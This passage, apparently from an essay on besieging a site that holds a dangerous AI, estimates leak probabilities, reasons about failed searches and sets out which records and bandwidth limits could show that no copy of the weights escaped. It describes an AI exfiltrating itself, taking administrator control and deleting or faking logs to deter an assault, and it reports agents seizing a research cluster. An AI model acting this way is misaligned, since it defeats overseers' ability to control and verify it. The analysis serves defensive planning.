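| 0.1% | 97% | 91% | 69% | 33% |
| 0.01% | 99.7% | 99.1% | 96% | 90% |

Nobody has measured these daily chances, and they are unlikely to stay constant. They may fall when a developer repairs a weakness, or rise as the AI gets better at finding one. If the daily chance starts at 0.1% and doubles every 90 days, the chance that no copy has left after 360 days is 26%, compared with 70% if the daily chance stays at 0.1%.

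In her 2025 talk, Lisa Thiergart said that no system could indefinitely contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. She still favours strong containment because it would give researchers time to work out how to make AI systems safe (Foresight Institute, *Lisa Thiergart*). She did not prove her claim about superintelligence, but there is good reason to take it seriously, because the barriers' designers have to think of every way out, and an AI much more capable than they are may think of one they missed.

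Other researchers are more hopeful that imperfect barriers can work for a long time. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that inspectors could tolerate a small leak, which would make isolation much cheaper. At 5 kilobits per second, leaking the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years. The argument is strong for the weights of today's models but weaker for state, since the full text of one instance, about 4 MB, could leak in under two hours.

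RAND's experts disagreed even more. Some thought SL3 protections would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states. They were discussing human attackers, so even the optimists did not claim that such protections would contain a superintelligence.

Containment only has to last from the moment the weights exist until the troops have destroyed them. If the daily chance of a leak is 1%, the chance that no copy has left is 74% when a siege ends 30 days after training, but about 3% when it ends after a year. Thiergart's view that containment only buys time is therefore a reason to act early if a siege is going to be necessary, rather than a reason to think that a siege can't work.

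### What an unsuccessful search shows

Even if no copy has left, the besieger may not know it. Suppose that, after taking the site, the besieger thinks there is a 20% chance that a copy exists outside. It carries out a search that would find such a copy 70% of the time, and finds nothing. Two possibilities remain:

- A copy exists and the search missed it, which had a chance of 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%.
- No copy exists, which had a chance of 80%.

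After the empty search, the chance that a copy exists is 6 ÷ (6 + 80), or about 7%. The result is weak evidence because the besieger already had an 86% chance of finding nothing. A single search would have to find 96% of copies to lower the estimate to 1%.

A second search that was equally good and fully independent would reduce the estimate from 7% to about 2%. But searches usually share weaknesses. If the first search scanned online servers and would have missed every disconnected drive, repeating it would miss the same drives. The estimate would stay at about 7% until the besieger tried something different, such as questioning the staff or tracing purchases of storage equipment.

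Finding a copy outside the site should often worry the besieger more, because it proves that containment failed at least once. Whoever let out one copy may have let out others. Brown and colleagues tested hidden marks in the weights that would help investigators trace a stolen copy to its source. The marks could lead investigators to the person responsible, but they can't show how many copies are still missing.

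Whether 7% is low enough depends on what a copy could do. A government might accept it if a remaining copy would need years to become dangerous. If one copy could quickly help make a weapon, the government would have to keep searching, even if no copy existed, perhaps for years after the site had fallen.

### Records that could show no copy left

Good records could reassure the besieger more than a search, because they concern the one building that every copy had to leave. To rule out a copy, they would have to cover:

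- every version of the weights that the developer saved, including those from training;
- all the data that left over every connection;
- everyone who entered, and every drive or computer that went in or out;
- every chip that could decrypt the weights.

The records would also have to go back to the start of training, because even perfect records of the past year would not show whether a copy left the site the year before.

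Records of the total amount of data that has left the site are especially useful, because the besieger doesn't need to understand the data. If only 20 GB has ever left over the network and the smallest useful version of the model is 105 GB, no useful version can have left that way. The besieger still has to be right about the smallest useful size and to rule out copies carried out on drives.

The lack of any reported theft is much weaker evidence. Ladish argues that most attacks by states are never detected, citing leaked American intelligence records in which most of the targets had never appeared in public reports. This does not prove that the victims missed the attacks, since some may have noticed and kept quiet, but a besieger who relied on public reports would miss the theft either way.

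#### If the AI can alter the records

An AI with administrator control of the site's ordinary servers could delete the record of a transfer, so a besieger could not simply trust the logs on those servers. The agents at OpenAI gained this kind of control over a research cluster in July.

An AI might also add false records of a transfer to another country and claim that destroying the building would achieve nothing, in order to discourage an assault. The besieger would then have to doubt evidence that a copy had left as well as evidence that none had.

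RAND's SL4 benchmark has a partial solution. The site sends its logs over a one-way link to a separate, isolated network, and the hardware prevents anyone from editing them. An AI that took over the main machines could stop sending logs or send false ones, but it could not erase the earlier entries. A sudden gap or change in the logs would be a warning.

A physical limit can provide evidence even if every log is false. A link limited to 52.5 GB per year can carry only about 13 GB in 90 days, an eighth of the 105 GB version. The besieger can inspect the link after taking the building, but would still need to be confident that the link was the only connection, that nobody had replaced the hardware, and that nobody had carried a drive out. Guards' notebooks, camera footage from an isolated system and the network company's own records could help confirm this, if the AI had no access to them.

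A besieger may still be able to tell whether a copy has leaked if the AI could alter only some of the records. If the AI could alter all of them, or if the site had no physical limit and kept no independent records, the besieger has to rely on searches and a guess about how likely a leak was. The owner has to install the limits and start the records before training begins, because no besieger can reconstruct them afterwards.
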